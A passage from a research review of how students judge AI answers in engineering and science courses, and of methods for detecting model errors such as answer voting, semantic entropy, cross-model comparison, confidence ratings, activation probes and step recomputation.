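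The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by picking one of each at random and checking how often people had rated the right one as more likely to be correct. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey to readers.

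In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths, each in sure, somewhat sure and unsure versions. One physics question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The shortest explanation stated only that the model was sure, or not sure, that the answer was velocity. The long one also explained why, and its typical length ranged from 64 to 115 words depending on the model.

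Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. People gave clearly lower estimates when the answer began "I am not sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own final answers to the questions did not. Participants had followed the model in 82% of their answers. When they departed from it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions, which suggests that readers who are warned to distrust an answer may still not know enough to correct it.

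These participants were more like students meeting a topic for the first time than students checking familiar material. In engineering and programming, the evidence on style is mostly self-reported. Seven of Kabir and colleagues' twelve participants said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive explanations led them to believe wrong answers. In the team's comparison of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with human ones, ChatGPT also used tentative words such as "perhaps" about 10% less often. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because Maus and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep its feedback under 100 words, and its errors still went mostly unmentioned.

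Students may also notice a mistake and forgive it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compares how computer science students respond to tutors they believe are human or AI. Students thought less of a tutor after a perceived mistake, but they usually explained the mistake away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. One student described some code as discarding everything except strings, when it discarded the strings, and the AI tutor accepted this. The student realised the error only when the tutor showed model answers, and then called the mistake "expected".

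### What students call hallucination and how they check

Most of what is known about how students check answers day to day comes from their own reports. In autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil used three open questions to ask 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi to give examples of hallucination, describe how they identify it and explain why it happens.

The students used the word "hallucination" broadly. Nearly a quarter of their 87 comments about specific problems concerned wrong or non-existent sources, and invented information was the next most common problem. They also counted vague or incomplete replies, attachments the model ignored, and conversations in which it kept suggesting a fix that had already failed. Several of these are other kinds of failure, since a vague reply, for example, may contain nothing false.

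Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that invented sources top the list because they are easy to check. A student can look up a reference in a minute, while finding a flaw in a derivation takes expertise. A survey of remembered hallucinations misses the errors that nobody noticed.

Of the 96 useful comments on detection, 54% described a judgment by feel, for example that an answer seemed illogical, too general or oddly long. The other 46% described some form of verification. Of these, 70% involved checking against something outside the model, such as lecture slides, a textbook or the result of running the code, and 30% involved repeating the question to the same model, requesting a source from it or asking how confident it was. The percentages are of comments rather than students, because one student could make several comments.

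One student reasoned that if the answer changes each time, the model is usually guessing. This check can catch arbitrary errors but not repeated ones, such as Model B's in the beam example. Judging answers by feel has a similar weakness, because a confident wrong answer with the right units and a real formula does not look suspicious.

Some students also mistakenly believed that a model searches a database and invents an answer only when the search fails. A student who believes this may wrongly feel safe asking about a standard topic, assuming that the database covers it.

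### Confidence and measured skill

In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) surveyed students in a first statics course at Boston University at the start and end of the spring 2026 semester. Of 196 students, 105 agreed to let the researchers use their data.

Over the semester, the share of students who had never used AI for mechanics fell from 33% to 6%, and the share who used it at least weekly rose from 37% to 51%. *TrussTutor-Bench*, from the same university, reports that by the end 84.2% agreed that they could evaluate whether an AI solution to a mechanics problem was correct. Many of the same students also worried about AI's accuracy on mechanics problems, but someone who expects errors may still feel able to catch them.

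The students' descriptions of how they checked AI answers suggest that some had less reason for confidence than others. At the end of the semester, 30 of 99 students described solving the problem again themselves, and 26 described reading through the AI's steps. Reading is a weaker check, because each step can follow from the last even when the first is wrong. Twelve described little checking or checked only in some circumstances, compared with 5 of 100 at the start of the semester. The counts are approximate, because three language models sorted the replies, with a fourth to settle disagreements, and no human checked a sample.

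The survey did not ask students to judge actual solutions, so it cannot show whether the 84.2% who claimed this skill had it. On four basic questions at Duke, students correctly judged 130 of 152 solutions, or 85.5%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the Duke figure is a share of judgments rather than of students who claim the skill.

Confidence has been a poor guide to performance in studies that compared the two. The Duke students who felt surest of their ability to detect hallucinations tended to score lower, although the correlation was not significant at the usual threshold (ρ = −0.301, p = .066). The Duke students were highly confident in most of their individual judgments, whether right or wrong. Among Krupp and colleagues' ChatGPT users, pretest scores were related to success on the Olympiad problems, but students' ratings of their own physics knowledge were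 not. The search group showed the reverse pattern, but it had only twelve people.

Geng and colleagues' data suggest another possible explanation for the link between frequent AI use and poor judgment at Duke. They divided students into quarters by marks on two paper midterms, taken without AI. At the start of the semester, 10 of 24 students in the top quarter had never used AI for mechanics, compared with 3 of 22 in the bottom quarter. If students who find the subject hard use AI more often, frequent users would be worse at judging solutions even if AI had no effect on them. Heavy use could also displace practice and weaken students' skills. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

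### What happens to learning

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in high-school mathematics, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in which chance decided who got an AI tool. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, nearly 1,000 students in Turkey took part, in three groups. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT running on GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only its usual resources, such as the textbook. All the students then took an exam without AI.

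The abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the main figures. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* adds the exam result for GPT Tutor.

| Group | Practice problems, compared with control | Exam without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

Practice results were therefore a misleading sign of learning, because they made both tools look very successful. Students with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the control group in practice but no better on the exam.

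Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to students using GPT-4 as a "crutch". PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer, according to the researchers' analysis of the chat logs. GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time, and students also copied its wrong answers.

### Harm from errors and harm from leaning on the tool

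Students may have scored 17% lower on the exam because they learned false methods from wrong answers, or because they learned little when they did not do the work. The practice results favour the second explanation. Students with GPT Base got more practice problems right than the control group but still did worse on the exam. Errors may also have contributed, since a fluent explanation of a false method might mislead a student more than a slip of their own.

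*TrussTutor-Bench* points out that GPT Tutor had two safeguards: it withheld direct answers, and it worked from verified solutions that the researchers had supplied. Students who used it therefore did more of the thinking and saw fewer errors. Either change, or both, could have prevented the harm.

*Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom exercise at Virginia Tech in which the AI's answers were right. Physics students, nearly all in their first year, worked on a problem about the Doppler effect, the change in pitch when a source of sound and a listener move relative to each other. They had not yet learned the formula and could use any chatbot to teach them. In the problem, the listener moved towards a stationary source. Nearly all the students got the right answer, and most rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10.

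They then had to solve a second problem from their notes, without AI. This time the source was moving, which needs a different formula. If v is the speed of approach, c the speed of sound and f the original frequency, the two cases are:

- moving listener: f × (1 + v/c)
- moving source: f / (1 − v/c)

For a 500 Hz tone and an approach at a tenth of the speed of sound, the first formula, for a moving listener, gives 550 Hz, and the second, for a moving source, gives about 556 Hz. Most students got the second problem wrong, and many seemed confident to the instructors. Often they did not see their error until someone explained why it matters whether the source or the listener is moving.

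The students here made the same kind of mistake as using PL/8 for the wrong beam, but they made it after receiving a correct answer to a different question. The exercise had no control group, so a textbook or a lecturer might have left them just as unprepared. It still shows that a correct AI answer can leave a student with false confidence. The share of students who agreed that help from a language model could give them a false sense of understanding rose from 58% before the lesson to 88% afterwards. The surveys were anonymous, and fewer students completed the second, so some of the change may reflect who answered.

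Students do not inevitably come to rely on the tool either. Geng and colleagues cite a trial in a university physics course in which a purpose-built AI tutor roughly doubled learning gains. Its designers followed the principles of active learning, in which students work through the material themselves, and like GPT Tutor it drew on verified solutions. They also cite an analysis of 16,851 conversations between students and ChatGPT in a course on artificial intelligence. Students who asked for help with concepts and code tended to do better in exams, while those who had ChatGPT write their reports tended to do worse. Because students chose how to use ChatGPT, existing differences between them may partly explain this pattern.

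To measure the harm from errors alone, researchers would have to keep students' use of the tool the same. They could give two groups the same hint-giving tutor, plant errors in some of its replies to one group, and then test both groups without AI. The result would help show what better models can fix. GPT Base ran on GPT-4 and was wrong about half the time, whereas the best current models solve nearly all introductory truss problems. Students who practise with these models will see far fewer wrong answers, but they can copy the correct ones just as easily.

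## Detecting errors by comparing several answers

A student without an answer key can still ask a model the same question several times and compare the replies. Three well-known methods use this idea: majority voting, a sentence-by-sentence check called SelfCheckGPT, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. All three need extra runs and miss errors that the model makes every time.

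### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model solves a problem K times at a temperature above zero, writing out its reasoning each time. A program extracts the final answers and keeps the most common one. The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistakes lead to different answers.

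In one of their examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The distance between the stops is 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 miles. When Google's PaLM model always took the most likely token, it subtracted only the 20 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached 25 in different ways.

With 40 runs per question, PaLM's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. A much weaker model, UL2, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 runs, which give most of the benefit. They also found that answers were more often right when more of the runs agreed, and proposed low agreement as a sign that a model cannot answer reliably, which makes the method useful for detecting errors as well as for choosing an answer.

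Taking a majority vote over several answers helps only if the right answer is the model's most likely one. Suppose a model always gives one of two answers to a question and is right in 60% of runs. The majority of 11 runs is then right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 41 runs about 90%. If the model is right in only 40% of runs, those figures fall to about 25% and 10%. On hard questions, voting can therefore lower accuracy, as *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out.

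Voting among several answers would have changed little for GPT-5.1 on the 20 mechanics questions. It could have made a real difference only on the three questions where the answers were divided, so the model would have scored between 70% and 85%, compared with 76% for a single run.

### SelfCheckGPT

Voting needs a short final answer that a program can count, but a paragraph may contain several claims, only some of them false. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore proposed checking each sentence separately:

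1. The model writes its main answer at temperature zero.
2. It answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. For every sentence of the main answer, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports it. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's score.

A sentence that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75 and is probably false.

The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained an error. They measured precision, the share of flagged sentences that were false, and averaged it over stricter and looser thresholds. Random flagging would score 73%, the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88%, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93%. On the harder task of finding completely false sentences in passages that were not entirely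 invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53% and random flagging 30%.

The full check takes a lot of computation. The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking each one meant generating 20 more passages and making 160 yes-or-no judgments. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Using a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions as the judge also worked almost as well and took less computation.

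Manakul and colleagues did not test their method on worked calculations, where it could fail in two ways. If a model uses PL/8 for the wrong beam in every sample, the samples all support the false sentence. A correct step might also look unsupported because the other samples solve the problem differently.

### Semantic entropy

Entropy is easy to compute for multiple-choice answers, but in free text two differently worded answers may mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues, of the Oxford group OATML, solved this by grouping answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy.

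The model first answers the question ten times at temperature 1. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. The formula is the same as for multiple-choice answers,

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is now the share of answers in each group. The main version of the method calculates p from token probabilities, but simply counting the answers works about as well and is possible with any chatbot.

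In the beam example, Model C answered 10 kN·m six times, 5 three times and 20 once. Its semantic entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy of ten answers is highest when they all differ in meaning, at ln 10, or 2.30. Model A, which is always right, and Model B, which gives the same wrong answer every time, both score 0, so the measure does not detect Model B's error. Grouping answers by meaning prevents a false alarm if Model A writes "10 kN·m" in half its runs and "10,000 N·m" in the others. Treating those as different answers would give an entropy of 0.69.

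OATML tested six open models on five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, life sciences and arithmetic. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The corresponding figures were 69% for entropy without grouping and 70% for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models date from 2023, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

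The method can also group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm. Anyone adapting the method to engineering would similarly have to decide whether 28.9 kN and 28.87 kN count as the same force.

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, replace the strict groups with partial membership, so an answer can belong 70% to one group and 30% to another. They report more stable estimates when there are few samples or the judgments of meaning are unreliable. Their method doesn't detect an error repeated in every answer, because identical answers still give an entropy of zero.

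### Varying errors and repeated errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this weakness matters. They took wrong answers from four open models and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They classed an error as repeated if all 15 answers meant the same as the original, and as varying otherwise. They then tested how well semantic entropy separated each kind of error from correct answers.

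For varying errors, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as less reliable than a right one in 82% to 92% of comparisons, depending on the model and question set. For repeated errors, the figure was only 36% to 54%, about the same as chance or worse. It can fall below 50% because a repeated error has almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little, so the method rates the wrong answer as more reliable.

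Tan and colleagues also compared nine models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this pattern holds for newer models, comparing answers will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

### Filtering tutoring hints

Voting worked well when many of a model's errors were inconsistent. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write worked solutions to about 75 mathematics problems as hints for learners. They then generated ten solutions to each problem and kept one with the most common answer. Six students with experience checking tutoring material judged the results.

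| Subject | Problems | Wrong hints, single answer | Wrong hints, after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

The 2% figures are averages over the six graders, since one wrong hint among 11 would be 9%. The most common answer was still wrong for about three of the 24 statistics problems, which asked about independent and mutually exclusive events. The sets are small and each covers one topic, so the result may not extend to a whole course.

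In a separate experiment, 274 online participants took a short test before and after practising with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Scores rose by 17 percentage points with ChatGPT's hints, 12 with the tutors' and 2 with none, although the difference between the two kinds of hint could be due to chance. The ChatGPT hints had been checked by hand, and problems with wrong hints had been removed. The experiment shows that correct hints can help, but it does not test hints filtered only by a vote.

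Checking every hint by hand took 47 minutes in total. That is little time for a fixed set of problems that many students will use, and a human can also catch repeated errors. Voting is more useful when a tutor has to answer new questions immediately.

### An audit with 265,000 answers

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether agreement among answers is a good enough sign of correctness to decide which ones to trust. For an assignment in a graduate computer science course, 53 participants put questions to GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano, all OpenAI models from 2025. They asked each question 50 times at temperature 1, producing 265,000 answers to 394 different questions.

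The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant compared two conditions on the same questions: nano with mini, mini with GPT-4.1, or mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On average, between two and three participants ran each question under each condition, so Ding could check whether errors recurred with different people and prompts.

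For each set of 50 runs, Ding computed agreement and recorded whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation (ρ) between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. Even if agreement predicted correctness perfectly, ρ would be below 1, because agreement takes many values and correctness takes only two. The maximum is about 0.87 when half the answers are right.

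The table shows results for the science test. "Wrong" means the majority answer was wrong. The row for plain GPT-4.1 mini comes from its comparison with GPT-4.1.

| Model | Mean agreement | Wrong, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 48% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 79% | 42% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
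| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 52% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but its consistency was the least useful for detecting errors. Trusting only answers with at least 80% agreement would have lowered its error rate from 52% to 48%, compared with a drop from 42% to 28% for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning. This may be because post-training concentrates a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the audit did not test this.

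Agreement was a better guide to correctness on the mathematics test, where ρ was between 0.31 and 0.59. With 1,000 possible answers, unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same number. The same is true of engineering calculations, but answers that share a mistake, such as using PL/8 for the wrong type of beam, will agree on the same wrong moment.

Many confident errors recurred across participants. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who ran them, with agreement of at least 80% and at most 30% of answers correct. On two questions whose correct answer was B, every participant got C as the majority answer under several conditions.

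### Shuffled options and fewer runs

Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the option letters. In a control experiment, Ding gave 48 science questions to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders for 56% of questions with GPT-4.1 and only 35% with GPT-4.1 mini. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whatever its content, compared with 25% for an even spread.

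Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, but these estimates are rough because they come from only 48 questions. A preference for certain letters could also have contributed to GPT-5.1's repeated errors in the Duke experiment, where every answer was a single letter. A student checking the answer to a multiple-choice question therefore gets a more demanding test by reordering the options than by repeating the question unchanged.

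Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers reached a consensus needed 20 runs on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. Using low agreement to pass hard questions to a larger model did not help. Accuracy was at most 36%, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1 mini was used for every question.

The 48% error rate applies to older models on hard questions and is not the general risk of trusting a consistent answer. If a model gets 95% of its homework questions right and most of its answers are consistent, it can't be wrong on half of the consistent ones. Some of the science questions may also be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, which would make the models look less accurate than they are. Ding did not include OpenAI's reasoning models, and the participants wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions. In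 a smaller repeat with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

### Newer models and easier questions

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and calculations based on company accounts. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, and wrote three variants of each kind. They then scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

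These models were wrong on 8.7% of the 23,170 items. Accepting only answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 kept 90% of the answers and reduced the error rate among them to 5.8%. About a third of the rejected answers were wrong, so low consistency was a useful warning, although most of the rejected answers were right.

However, 60% of the errors were among the accepted answers. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A stricter threshold hardly helped, because most of these errors had perfect or near-perfect consistency. In the free-form calculations, the closest match to engineering homework, 271 of 327 errors (83%) passed the filter.

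This result agrees with Ding's on which errors escape detection but suggests a lower risk. For GPT-4.1 on the science test, about 71% of wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement, calculated from the published shares. In the finance study, a consistent answer was much less likely to be wrong, mainly because the models answered far more of the questions correctly. In the SimpleQA experiment, where four models answered each question twice, comparing answers removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong ones, so the value of comparison also depends on the kind of question.

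### Asking a different model

If one model always makes the same mistake, another might not. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the open model Qwen2.5-14B's repeated errors were also repeated errors of Llama 3.1 70B. For all four models they tested, a detector was better at identifying repeated errors when it also used information from a second model's internal numbers.

Models share many wrong answers, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

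Ding found the same between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models from Anthropic, using 46 of the science questions.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain letters. The excess for Opus could still be a coincidence (p = .07), and a faulty answer key may explain some of the shared "errors". All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions.

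These percentages leave out the questions that the second model answered correctly, where a comparison would have exposed the error. If GPT-4.1 got about 24 of the 46 questions wrong, in line with its overall error rate, then Claude Opus would have given a different answer to about 18 of those 24 and the same wrong answer to about six. Asking a second model can therefore expose many errors even when the two models give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

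A vote among many models is less effective than one would expect from their number. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models acting as judges share errors about as much when they come from different companies as when they come from the same one, and proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together.

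*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that a consensus vote between models can select correct solutions better than a model trained to score each reasoning step, and that the level of agreement can be used to decide when to abstain. According to its analysis, the approach works only if the models' errors are not strongly correlated.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why choosing a model from another company may matter less than choosing an accurate one. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

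p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is r = 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, while keeping r at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate lowers it to 2.0%. In experiments with 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced r by about 0.1. When they used the models' internal numbers to judge claims, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading those numbers, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

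Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that can prove some shared errors without an answer key. The check presents each model with a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A student could ask in separate conversations whether a loaded truss member is in tension and whether it is in compression. If the model answers yes to both, it has made a mistake. But if it consistently mistakes a compressed member for one in tension, it will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and the check will not detect the error.

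## Detecting errors from a model's confidence and by outside checks

Comparing several answers misses the errors that a model repeats every time. Measuring the model's confidence in a single answer might catch some of them, and so might testing the answer against something outside the model, such as a source, a program or the laws of mechanics.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is the rating a model writes when a user asks how likely its answer is to be right. It can be a percentage or a phrase. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

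These ratings tend to be too high, especially on hard questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they averaged 59%, but most were underconfident on easier science questions. In another task, the models guessed a person's age at death and rated their chance of being close. For the narrowest range, they put that chance at 34% on average, when it was really about 10%.

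A model's confidence ratings can be far too high and still help to rank problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. It solved nine (10%) of the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, although its average forecast for them was 62%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ratings to choose where to start, although nine successes are too few to measure precisely how well they rank problems.

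Comparing ratings from different models is less useful. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered 97% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a non-technical task, judging the age of a text's author. For five of them, accuracy either did not improve or got worse as confidence rose.

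Training can improve a model's confidence ratings. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model for calibration made its stated confidence in wrong answers much lower, with no loss of accuracy.

### The probability that an answer is true

A programmer can also measure a model's confidence without asking it to write a rating. In a method called P(True), the programmer shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True".

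P(True) depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answers either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. Across six open models, P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. When the models instead chose a phrase to express their confidence, the difference was 27 points.

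Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. However, the test favoured any method that lowers confidence, because the researchers asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, and three of the four were wrong. A student can try this by pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking neutrally how likely it is to be right, but it is uncertain how much this helps with a worked engineering solution.

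Ding compared these signals with agreement between runs, using GPT-4.1 mini and 50 of the graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Combining the three signals reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 13 percentage points, from 30 for agreement alone. On the competition mathematics questions, the model stated a usable confidence in only 3 of 50 cases, each time close to 92%, although it got most of the questions wrong.

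### Probes on internal activations

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether an answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained and tested probes as follows:

1. The model answers questions that have known answers.
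2. A program or another language model marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The researchers record the activations at one layer and one token of each answer.
4. The probe learns a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum separates right answers from wrong ones.
5. The researchers test the probe on questions it has not seen.

Earlier probes usually read the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues got better results by reading the token that contains the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

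Each method's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 for guessing). The table shows results for two open models when each method used the answer token.

| Signal | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the least certain answer token | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
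| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

These scores come from probes trained and tested on the same kind of question. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on the others, it usually did better than guessing but rarely better than the model's token scores alone. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe trained on trivia may therefore be unreliable at detecting errors in beam calculations.

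Repeated errors were also hard to identify. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes on the model's activations to predict the pattern of answers from a single one. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those where the same wrong answer dominated. When most of the answers were wrong but at least one was right, using a probe to choose between them still raised accuracy substantially. The activations can therefore contain information about the right answer even when the model usually writes a wrong one.

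Later work has improved transfer only partly. A probe may fail on new questions because it has learned a shortcut, such as treating long answers as wrong. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to judge whether that word was accurate. Every answer appeared equally often with the accurate word and the inaccurate one, so answer length alone could not predict the correct judgment. Probes trained on one trivia set scored 0.57 to 0.74 on two others, and beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. The models were small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and all the questions were factual.

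Probes that read the question before the model starts to answer can become less reliable when the model reasons more. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used such probes to predict success in mathematics and programming. When they raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-20b from low to high, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76 at high effort. Success may be harder to predict in advance at high effort because it depends more on reasoning that the model has yet to do.

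*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that simple measures of output confidence beat probes in every model it tested above 410 million parameters. This seems to contradict Orgad and colleagues, but the two studies may have probed different tokens. *Detection Without Correction* describes probes as useful because they provide a signal before the first word of the answer. When Orgad and colleagues probed the end of the question, their probe scored 0.72 for Llama 3 in mathematics, also below the 0.89 from token scores.

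A student using an ordinary chat window can ask the model how confident it is or repeat the question, but cannot see P(True) or a probe's output. Computing P(True) requires token probabilities, which are available from open models and some programming interfaces. Probing the answering model requires its activations, so if the model is closed, only the company that runs it could do this.

### Recomputing the steps

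Outside checks don't rely on the model's confidence. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, measured several such checks on engineering problems. Their benchmark has 150 templates from five branches of engineering, each a Python program that picks realistic values, writes a question and calculates every intermediate quantity. Eleven models answered 2,250 problems each and scored between 80.8% and 98.8%, with half credit for partly correct answers.

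One check recomputes every calculation that a solution displays. It would flag "10 × 4/8 = 6" but pass "10 × 4/8 = 5", even if the problem required a 4 instead of the 8. On 300 solutions that experts had marked step by step, 87% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but it found only 32% of the wrong steps. It also found errors in solutions with correct final answers. In the main test, it flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model, and an expert confirmed 171 of 189 flags.

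Gull and colleagues planted errors in solutions and asked language models to judge individual steps. Some steps misstated a rule but still led to the right answer, while others contained an arithmetic error.

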